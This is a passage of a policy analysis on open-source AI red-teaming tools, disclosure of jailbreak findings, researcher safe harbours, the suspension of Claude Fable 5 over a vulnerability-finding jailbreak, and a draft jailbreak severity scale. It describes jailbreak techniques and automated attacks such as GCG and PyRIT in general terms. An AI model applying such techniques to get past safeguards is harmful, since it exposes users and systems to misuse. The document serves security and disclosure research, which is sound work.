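| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Part of evaluating systemic risk | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Published July 2025 |
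| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Disclosure of any third-party role | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No specific test | Disclosure of any third-party role | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No specific test | Annual independent audit | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
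| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Not a legal duty | External auditor, voluntary | Signed September 2026 |

The dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which notes that the three state laws share a basic design. All three address catastrophes and leave out smaller harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An AI shop assistant that leaks customers' orders falls far below that threshold. None of the rules in the table requires the retailer to test it, although data-protection law may punish the leak afterwards.

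### Official guidance and free tools

Governments have done more for smaller companies through guidance. Singapore is the clearest case of a government promoting an open tool. In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the country's technology regulator, released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that combines benchmarks with red teaming. Singapore's official starter kit for testing applications built on language models refers developers to Moonshot. A small company therefore gets a list of things to test and a program for testing them, which helps more than just being told to red-team.

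The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers should test models and applications for security before release, preferably using independent testers. The UK AI Security Institute also gives away testing software called Inspect, though it takes more skill to set up for security testing than a ready-made scanner.

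Government guidance is the most plausible way for open tools to become part of standard practice. Officials who recommend an expensive commercial product invite complaints about cost and favouritism, and they can avoid most of these by recommending a free program with public code. But such guidance is voluntary, so companies that ignored garak can also ignore a government's starter kit.

### What leads companies to test

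Free tools, legal duties, customer demands and incidents could each explain why more companies test now than in 2020. None of the surveys and audits above separates their effects.

In the 2020 interviews, hardly anyone used the tools that were available, which suggests that free tools are not enough on their own. Today's tools are better and suit language models, so more people may use them now, but a lack of skill is still an obstacle. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), half of the respondents named a lack of in-house expertise as a top barrier to securing AI, and 75% of security chiefs said that they relied on existing controls. Pentera sells security testing, so it has a reason to draw attention to the problem. However, the finding about expertise fits the experiments on scanners, in which a beginner often could not tell which results to trust.

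Legal duties cannot explain much of the testing so far. Most of the rules are recent, the Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and the leading developers were working with outside testers before any of these laws applied. The law may have had more effect on documentation. The Future of Life Institute notes that five large developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Several of them weakened their promises to pause development in the same period, so the fuller frameworks were not always stricter.

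In the Agent Index, 25 of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, security certifications that corporate buyers routinely ask for. Only five had any safety test results to show. The simplest explanation is that companies provide the evidence their customers ask for, and few customers ask how an agent performs under attack. If so, a testing requirement in a large buyer's standard contract might increase testing more than another free scanner would.

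Incidents have changed security practices before. According to Kumar and colleagues, after the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web-server software in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months in January 2002 to fix known security bugs. The resulting security process became a model for the industry, and 122 organisations were using some form of it by 2020. Their interviews suggest that one embarrassing failure can also shape what people worry about. Ten organisations named data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns from, as the attack that would hurt them most. Kumar and colleagues thought this might be because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016.

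Asking companies directly would help a little. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) sets out to examine through interviews whether time, ethics and money affect the adoption of security practices. Interviews can reveal reasons researchers had not considered. But people may misjudge why their company did something, or say it was out of concern for security when a customer required it.

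Researchers could measure the effect of a law more convincingly by comparing companies that it covers with similar ones that it does not. Suppose the share that tests before release rises from 30% to 60% among covered companies, and from 30% to 45% among the others. The law's estimated effect is

(60 − 30) − (45 − 30) = 15 percentage points,

provided that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The frontier laws are poor candidates for such a study, because they cover only a handful of companies and those are unlike any others. A rule that applied to ordinary businesses in one industry or one state would suit it much better.

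The effect of a free tool is harder to isolate because everyone can download it on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers could run an experiment in which they offer a random half of a few hundred small companies help installing a scanner, then check both halves' systems for known weaknesses at launch. This would measure the effect of the help as well as the tool, but it would at least show whether cost and inconvenience are what keep companies from testing.

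Without a study like that, the value of f in the break-even model (the extra share of deployers that a release persuades to test) remains a guess. A very generous estimate would assume that free tools caused the whole 27-point rise in the World Economic Forum's figures between 2025 and 2026, and that every new process included real attack testing. If each company then fixed 30% of its weaknesses, as in the earlier invented example, f × r would be 0.27 × 0.30, or about 8%. Release would break even only if attempts rose by no more than about 9%. A longer period might show a larger gain, and this calculation leaves out repairs that suppliers make to hosted models. But for the applications themselves, the increase in testing so far could offset only a small increase in attacks.

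## How tool makers decide what to publish and what to hold back

People who build attack tools have to decide what to publish without knowing how much testing or how many attacks a release will lead to. Most explain the decision in a few sentences. Their choices range from releasing everything to describing an attack but leaving out the parts that make it work.

### PyRIT

Microsoft released PyRIT in full in February 2024, saying that it wanted to help organisations everywhere innovate responsibly. It did not discuss misuse in the announcement. Later that year, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) wrote in their paper *PyRIT* that packaging published attacks this way "lowers the barrier to entry". They meant this as a benefit to security researchers, but it is also the critics' main objection.

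Microsoft's red team addressed misuse in its January 2025 paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, quoting a comparison with a broom, which can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head. The team acknowledged that PyRIT can jailbreak a model automatically with help from an uncensored version of a powerful model such as GPT-4.

The download did not include that uncensored model, so someone who installed PyRIT in 2024 still needed a model that would write attacks. By 2026 such models were much easier to find. Trim, for example, recommended a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed. This wider availability, rather than anything in Microsoft's code, has probably made the release more useful to attackers.

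Even the seemingly cautious choice to include only well-known jailbreaks, as the first version of PyRIT did, can keep prompts available after their original source disappears. Lopez Munoz and colleagues took their templates from a public website, jailbreakchat.com, which had gone offline by the time they wrote the paper, so PyRIT preserved prompts that might otherwise have become harder to find. The risk is probably small because the prompts are old.

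Microsoft also accepted every outside contribution to its framework in the first few months. By July 2024, a partnership with Stanford had added GCG, the automated attack that Zou and colleagues published a year earlier. A maker who releases a framework is therefore also deciding whether to distribute attacks that other people add later.

PyRIT had 1,500 GitHub stars in July 2024. Rubinlake reports about 4,500 stars in autumn 2026 and about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September. These figures don't show who uses it, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* describes extensive use by Microsoft and other model developers.

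PyRIT is now the basis of other tools besides the hosted Foundry scanner, including RAMPART, an open-source framework that Microsoft introduced in 2026. RAMPART lets engineers run attack tests alongside their ordinary software tests while they are still building an agent. Supporters of open release hoped for this kind of early, routine testing, although RAMPART's release alone is not evidence of wide use. There is still no public report of a confirmed attack with PyRIT.

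### GCG and Cybench

Zou and colleagues released the code for GCG in 2023 after sharing their findings with the major developers whose models it affected. They argued that any dedicated team could have discovered the technique. Within about 14 months, others had packaged it in PyRIT and Broken Hill, so less skilled users no longer had to adapt the research code.

Attackers do not seem to have rushed to use GCG. Microsoft's red team observed that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings GCG produces. Methods like GCG need a lot of computing power and usually full access to a model, which most commercial systems do not provide, so less capable attackers probably found simple prompts more attractive. Forum posts are a poor guide to what the most capable attackers do.

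*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the fullest written justifications for releasing attack code. The benchmark consists of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions and an AI agent that attempts them. The targets are ordinary software, not AI systems, but its makers faced the same choice about what to publish. They cited several research teams that had published their code and one group of papers whose researchers had withheld details, and then released everything.

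"Cybench" defends the release of its benchmark and agent partly by arguing that AI agents were still weak. The best model solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single attempt without hints. Without hints, no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken nearly 25 hours. The paper also compares its agent to Metasploit, a security testing tool that is widely used even though criminals can use it too.

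The remaining reasons were that policymakers needed evidence about what such agents could do, outsiders could not easily run the tests that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had built, and other scientists needed the code to check the results.

British and American government tests reported in July 2026 showed that the argument about weak agents no longer held. Zhang and colleagues had expected agents to improve rapidly and admitted that their release might speed up that improvement. Their argument about the need for evidence has held up better, but it supports publishing the tasks more strongly than publishing the agent. Zhang and colleagues did not discuss releasing one without the other.

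They also argued that because similar code was already public, any added risk would be minimal. This can be true of each release and still mislead when many teams rely on it. Suppose ten teams each publish a tool that raises the number of attacks by 5%. Together they raise it by

1.05^10 − 1 ≈ 63%.

In the break-even model, f × r must reach about 5% for one such release to break even, and 1 − 1/1.63, or about 39%, for all ten to do so. No team decided to take a risk of that size, which is a good reason to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, what the whole field should publish.

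### Anthropic's red-team data

In 2022, Anthropic chose to publish 38,961 attacks on its own models, with ratings of how well each one worked. It had hired 324 American crowdworkers to make AI assistants say harmful things (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*).

They listed arguments for and against releasing the data. One argument for release was that researchers could use the data to build filters and study automated attacks. Few groups could afford to collect their own, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000 and the full cost was at least ten times higher. An earlier public collection of about 5,000 conversations also seemed to have been useful.

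But releasing the data could also help someone train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in systems already in use. The conversations could upset readers and might contain personal information. People could also pick out the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press.

Companies rarely admit that last concern. Ganguli and colleagues said that most organisations have strong incentives not to share what their red teams find, partly because it can be embarrassing. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is withholding results to prevent misuse or to protect its reputation, so a list that includes both reasons is more credible than one that mentions only public safety.

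Anthropic removed conversations that a filter had flagged for personal details. It did not release the model that scored replies for harmfulness, but it did publish the scores, which would help anyone who wanted to train a rough substitute.

The researchers consulted academics and people from three other companies, who generally favoured release. Even so, the researchers wrote that they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum. The subject matter probably made the decision easier, because much of it was offensive without giving anyone a dangerous new ability. In the small sample that reviewers labelled, the most common categories were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying.

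Garak's developers later trained the small model in the tool's attack-generation module on some of these conversations. This gave defenders one of the benefits Ganguli and colleagues had listed, automated red teaming.

### 0DIN and the value of a delay

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, pays researchers who discover new ways to attack AI systems. In April 2026 it released a free scanner, built on garak, under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the release included six probes from the bug bounty programme and 179 community probes covering 35 families of weakness. 0DIN reserves nearly 500 more "pre-disclosure" probes for a managed edition for businesses, which gives customers notice of techniques before they become public.

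Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN only slightly stronger while leaving the rest of the internet weaker. It calls the release a meaningful portion of what its researchers had found, but it has so far released only six probes, about 1% of the bounty probes it mentions.

Waiting to publish can be justified if the developer uses the delay to repair its model, because every company that builds on that model then benefits, including those that have never heard of 0DIN.

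When a tool maker shares an unpublished attack only with subscribers, they gain more than other companies do. The retailer from the earlier example could test its assistant against the attack, add a filter, or cut off access to sensitive orders. A competitor without a subscription would get no warning. If an attacker discovers the technique independently, the competitor is exposed and may not know what to look for.

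That becomes more likely over time. Suppose each of 500 unpublished techniques has a 5% chance every month of being discovered by some attacker. The expected number that attackers know after t months is

500 × (1 − 0.95^t).

That is about 132 after six months and 230 after a year. The 5% is invented, but at any steady rate of discovery, fewer secrets remain to protect as the delay goes on, while most defenders still know nothing about them.

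Mozilla also has a commercial reason to delay publication, because customers have less reason to pay for a probe once it is free. If a developer fixes a flaw in March and the probe stays private until December, the nine-month delay may benefit Mozilla more than the public. There is no evidence that Mozilla has prolonged a delay for this reason. But it has publicly committed only to keep adding probes "over time" as researchers discover and disclose new vulnerabilities. A promise to publish within a set period after a fix would be more reassuring.

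The announcement also does not mention vetting customers. If payment is the only requirement, a criminal could subscribe through a front company. With a managed service, Mozilla could at least cut off a customer it caught misusing it. Mozilla offers businesses free assessments too, so some companies can learn about their weaknesses without paying, though the offer does not promise them the unpublished probes.

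### FAR.AI and the UK institute

FAR.AI published some of its information and shared the rest with a vetted group. In the public report, Timm and colleagues described the types of jailbreak they used, their test method, the results for each model and the defences they recommended. They shortened the example conversations and removed details that might help someone repeat the successful attacks. Before publication, they sent frontier companies an unredacted version and gave the affected suppliers the full conversations.

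Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report if they give their name, organisation and intended use. The policy excludes small companies that build on these models. A company using Grok 4.5 can learn from the public report that the model failed, but it can't test its own filter against the withheld attacks.

Redacting jailbreaks can make sense even when they came mostly from public sources, because the sensitive part is knowing which techniques work well together on current models. The expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones, and a full list of the successful ones would give that expertise to anyone who copied it.

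It is hard to tell what the private warnings achieved. A later Grok model ranked third in F5's separate index. The warnings may have led xAI to fix the problems, but xAI could also have improved the model for other reasons.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack. The institute withheld the code, attack strings and some details to limit the attack's spread. It had first informed Anthropic and OpenAI, which both developed countermeasures.

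### The criteria that recur

Makers return to much the same considerations, though they disagree about what follows from them. The table covers what each one published.

| Release | Was it already public? | Was there a fix? | What could the recipient use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRIT, first version | The jailbreak prompts were | Not a stated condition | Complete software, but no attacking model |
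| GCG | Similar ideas were, the method was new | No complete fix | Working attack code |
| Cybench | The competition tasks were, the agent was new | Not relevant to the test systems | Tasks and a working agent |
| Anthropic's data | No | Not a stated condition | Attack conversations and scores |
| 0DIN's six bounty probes | Newly named | Mozilla says it had "closed the loop" | Ready-made tests |
| FAR.AI's public report | Mostly adapted from public techniques | Known defences that others already used | Descriptions and results |
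| UK institute's post | No | Countermeasures at two developers | A partial description |

Mozilla's phrase suggests that someone had dealt with the six techniques before publication, but it does not establish that every affected system was safe. Zou and colleagues published without waiting for a complete fix. The UK institute withheld working material even after both developers had responded, because an attack that is hard to block completely can remain dangerous. Some makers therefore treat the lack of a full fix as a reason to warn people, while others treat it as a reason to say less. Carlini disagrees with Shevlane and Dafoe on this same point.

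Microsoft wants PyRIT to reduce the skill that testing requires. FAR.AI removed details because reducing the skill required also helps attackers. The UK institute said that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce its attack, even with the institute's help. Releasing the code would have saved attackers those weeks. But withholding the software around an attack does little good if the attack is a sentence that anyone can type and that is already public.

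**Prior publication.** Makers often treat material as already public if its parts are public. This is reasonable for a single old prompt, but the FAR.AI results show that the choice of parts can matter more than the parts themselves. A maker who publishes 60 known techniques and marks the five that work best on this month's models has released new information.

A retailer that wants to test its own AI assistant needs tools it can run, which is a reason to release PyRIT and the free 0DIN probes. When a hosted model has a flaw, its supplier needs the full details most, and a researcher can send those privately. The case for publishing code is therefore stronger when thousands of separate companies each have something to repair. Scientists who want to check a result may also need the code, but gated access can serve many of them.

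The severity of the possible harm probably explains these decisions as much as any of the considerations above. FAR.AI and the UK institute were dealing with jailbreaks for weapons and other serious misuse, while much of Anthropic's 2022 data was abusive or unethical text. It makes sense to withhold more when one successful attack could be catastrophic, but withholding as much would be excessive for a test that makes a shopping assistant swear.

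### Measuring the effect of withholding

These makers give reasons for expecting their restrictions to help, but none estimates how many attacks the restrictions prevented. Mitra and Ransbotham's study of conventional software covered only flaws that eventually became public, so it provides little evidence about a permanent redaction like FAR.AI's.

The UK institute's figure of several weeks is some evidence of how long withholding details can delay an attack, but it comes from one researcher who had help. A more skilled attacker might need less time, and an ordinary criminal might need much more. A better test would give the same redacted description to several independent teams with different levels of skill and record how long each took to build a working attack.

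Mozilla could measure the effect of delay more directly because it has so many unpublished probes. If developers had fixed the flaws behind 200 of them, Mozilla could publish a random half immediately and the other half six months later, while model suppliers counted the malicious attempts that matched each technique. If the published half attracted 30 attempts per probe and the unpublished half 20, release would have multiplied attempts by 1.5, which is an estimate of m for those techniques.

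Suppliers would have to distinguish attackers from customers running the scanner, since both send the same prompts. To help estimate the benefit, they could also count how many customers found and repaired a related weakness in each half. Testing only fixed flaws would limit the danger, but the results might not apply to unfixed ones, where the decision to withhold matters most.

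## Reporting flaws before publishing them

FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the GCG researchers all had contacts at the developers and warned them before publishing. Someone without such contacts who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere safe to report it, and may already have broken the company's terms of use by looking for it. Conventional software has had a routine for reporting flaws privately since the 1980s, and several groups are trying to build one for AI.

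### How coordinated disclosure works for software

CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that issued the advisory on SATAN, has taken in reports of software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how the centre handles a report today, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the customs that grew up around the process. A typical case goes like this:

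1. The finder reports the flaw privately, either to the company that makes the software or to CERT/CC, which has an online platform for the purpose called VINCE.
2. CERT/CC's experts review the report. If it holds up, they contact the affected companies, including those that built the faulty component into their own products.
3. Everyone observes an embargo, traditionally of a few months, while the companies prepare fixes. The finder can still warn other affected parties in private.
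4. CERT/CC can give the flaw a CVE ID, a public reference number that lets everybody be sure they are discussing the same flaw.
5. Once the fixes are out, CERT/CC publishes a note about the flaw, and the finder can publish too.

The finder must wait before publishing the flaw, but the company cannot keep it secret for good. CERT/CC helps most when a flaw affects many companies, because a single finder or vendor rarely knows everyone who uses the affected component.

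### Why AI flaws fit badly

A jailbreak may work on several developers' models, as the text produced by GCG did. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Someone who finds a jailbreak therefore has to report it to each developer separately, on forms with seven to 53 fields. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

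It is also hard to decide when an embargo should end. For most software flaws, it can end once there is a patch. A developer who learns of a jailbreak may only cut its success rate from 90% to 5%, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as a fix. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof rules out only perfect protection, so a developer may still block a particular technique very well, but "wait until the model is secure" is not a usable rule. An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model has no natural end, because people can keep the old copy.

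People can usually look for flaws in a program on their own computer without permission. Testing a hosted model requires an account, and a jailbreak test involves requesting what the usage policy forbids. Testers might therefore prefer to report flaws anonymously, but only three of the 12 reporting systems allow it.

Developers and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they decide which flaws to fix first partly by whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's reporting forms include a question about this.

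### What each developer offers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the channels for reporting jailbreaks as they stood in August 2026.

| Developer | Channel | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty (a programme that pays finders) for accepted researchers | No disclosure without consent, even of fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; the finder coordinates the date of publication and may tell other developers |
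| OpenAI, for the same four kinds of weapon | Bug bounty for accepted researchers | A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address; the bounty programme excludes model behaviour | No stated guarantee |
| Meta | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | Not applicable |

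The confidentiality terms have no end date, so they go well beyond an embargo. They also seem to leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI may tell Anthropic that it works on Claude too. If not, the terms block the most important warning about a jailbreak that works across models. Longpre and colleagues list both companies as allowing public disclosure, but that probably refers to the companies' general software vulnerability programmes, which have different rules from the weapons bounties.

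Developers also grade the reports they receive, usually by criteria the finder cannot see. A company that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has a reason to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak. Gleave says that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee to act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

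This is the experience of two people who would benefit from more open and better-funded channels. But they quote the companies' own confidentiality terms, so that part of the complaint does not depend on their impressions.

### The developers' reasons

There is a good argument for some confidentiality. Someone who publishes a jailbreak too early lets attackers use it before the developer can respond. A model's answers about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves, even after the developer has fixed the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers. But they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to tell governments and other affected developers immediately.

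Anthropic has argued that paid channels reduce risk because someone who finds a jailbreak and has no legitimate buyer may sell it on the black market. This is a reason to offer a bounty, but not to require permanent silence in return. Several commenters on Hacker News objected to the terms of OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and one said that the subject interested them but that signing was a lot to ask. Comments like these can't show how many capable testers stay away because of such terms.

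Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure programme is not suited to the task. They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if repairs do take a long time, Google would still need the information to begin. Its feedback button lets users flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's programme does cover three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, but sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

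Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. Legal scholars have described that incentive since at least 2024. The motive is plausible, but no direct evidence shows that it explains the silence of SpaceXAI or any other company.

### Legal protection for testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect people from legal action if they test a system in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect their accounts from suspension. Losing an account can end a researcher's unrelated projects that use the same model. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance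 to appeal.

The 2024 paper also describes less visible effects, based on its writers' experience and informal conversations. Some researchers test milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, and others share their findings only with close contacts. Informal conversations cannot show how common these practices are, but if they are common, published research will understate what current models can be made to do.

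Researchers who test conventional software are better protected than those who test AI systems. Many companies promise not to take legal action against them, and in 2022 the US Justice Department said that good-faith security research should not lead to charges. The department defines such research in terms of security flaws, so the policy may not cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for similar protection for AI testing.

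One objection is that criminals can claim to be researchers, as the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits approve testers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Advance approval makes false claims harder, but it favours people those institutions already know. Anyone suspended could appeal, but they might lose weeks waiting for a decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* would also require researchers to preserve privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business.

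HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, has since written a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can adopt alongside an older one for ordinary software. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* describes the new promise but names no AI developer that has adopted it. Anthropic uses HackerOne for its Fable 5 programme, but this does not mean that it has adopted the safe harbour.

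### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic opened that programme after a US government order over a jailbreak forced Fable 5 offline. Much of what is known about the episode comes from Anthropic.

The company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, despite safeguards that should have stopped it from looking for them. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report.

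On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The ban included the company's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Unlike the draft rules at issue in the older dispute about intrusion software, this order stopped a service that people were already using.

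Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities the company had seen were minor and already known.

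Anthropic's strongest claim is that weaker models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. According to the report, all eight models the company tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it was eager to make its product available again.

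Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, gave some outside support to the milder claim that the requests were defensive. Anthropic showed her the Amazon report, and in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) she said that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. Willison (2026) quotes an account in which she says that Anthropic is not paying her. But Anthropic chose whom to consult, and whether a request is defensive is a separate question from what weaker models can do.

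The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to a single safety filter for the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding.

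CAISI, the American government testing centre, examined the safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, the only source for the verdict, CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its post.

Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI's search in July found none either, although it left out the adaptive attacks most likely to succeed. Resilient Cyber mentions that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken the model, but it doesn't establish how broad the claimed jailbreak was.

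Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. One person who spoke to Axios had already called the order a de facto licensing regime. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

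The episode could discourage reporting, because other developers have now seen a company lose its main product for more than two weeks over what may have been a minor bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also see a benefit, since they think the outside pressure explains why Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is so much more open than its channel for weapons.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

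The government and the company had no agreed way to rate the severity of the Amazon jailbreak. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four measures.

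| Measure | What it asks | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | It does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
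| Ease of weaponization | How much work and prompting skill does it take to turn the recipe into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the recipe? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

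Anthropic illustrates the shortcut with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in Log4j, logging software used in a huge number of programs. If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have learned of an undefended way into systems all over the world. Even if the jailbreak had worked only for that flaw, and so scored zero for breadth, assessors could have raised the level because the flaw was so serious.

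If somebody jailbroke a model today and it found Log4Shell in the same way, the result would be CJS-0. Every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain would be zero.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a database attack like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

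If Anthropic is right that weaker models could match the Amazon jailbreak, the scale it has proposed would probably rate that jailbreak CJS-0 too, even though it took Anthropic's own model offline. The scale may still be sensible, since Amazon is helping to draft it and the comparison with existing tools is close to what this field calls marginal risk. But that low rating is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

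### What the scale implies for publication

Publishing a jailbreak gives it the full score for discoverability, so the same technique becomes more severe on the day it appears. The draft gives four as the top score for capability gain. Suppose that the other three measures also run from zero to four. With invented scores, the life of a jailbreak might look like this:

| Stage | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
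| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The finder tells only the developer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The finder publishes the method | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Somebody adds it to a free tool | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Freely available models can do the same work without it | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

The second and third rows separate the effect of publishing a method from the effect of packaging it. A prompt that already circulates on forums has the maximum discoverability score, so repeating it in a paper does not raise that score.

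The last row explains why a jailbreak that deserves an embargo today may be safe to publish in a year. A CJS-0 rating means that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they lack, but they may still be able to do harm. If a company releases an open-weight model that writes the same exploits for anyone who asks, comparable jailbreaks of closed models drop to CJS-0 at once, even though attackers have become more capable. A scale like this can help decide whether to publish one jailbreak, but not whether the whole field is publishing too much.

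Oddly, finders also lower a flaw's CJS score by keeping it secret. If a developer used CJS levels to set bounties, the most responsible reporters could earn the least.

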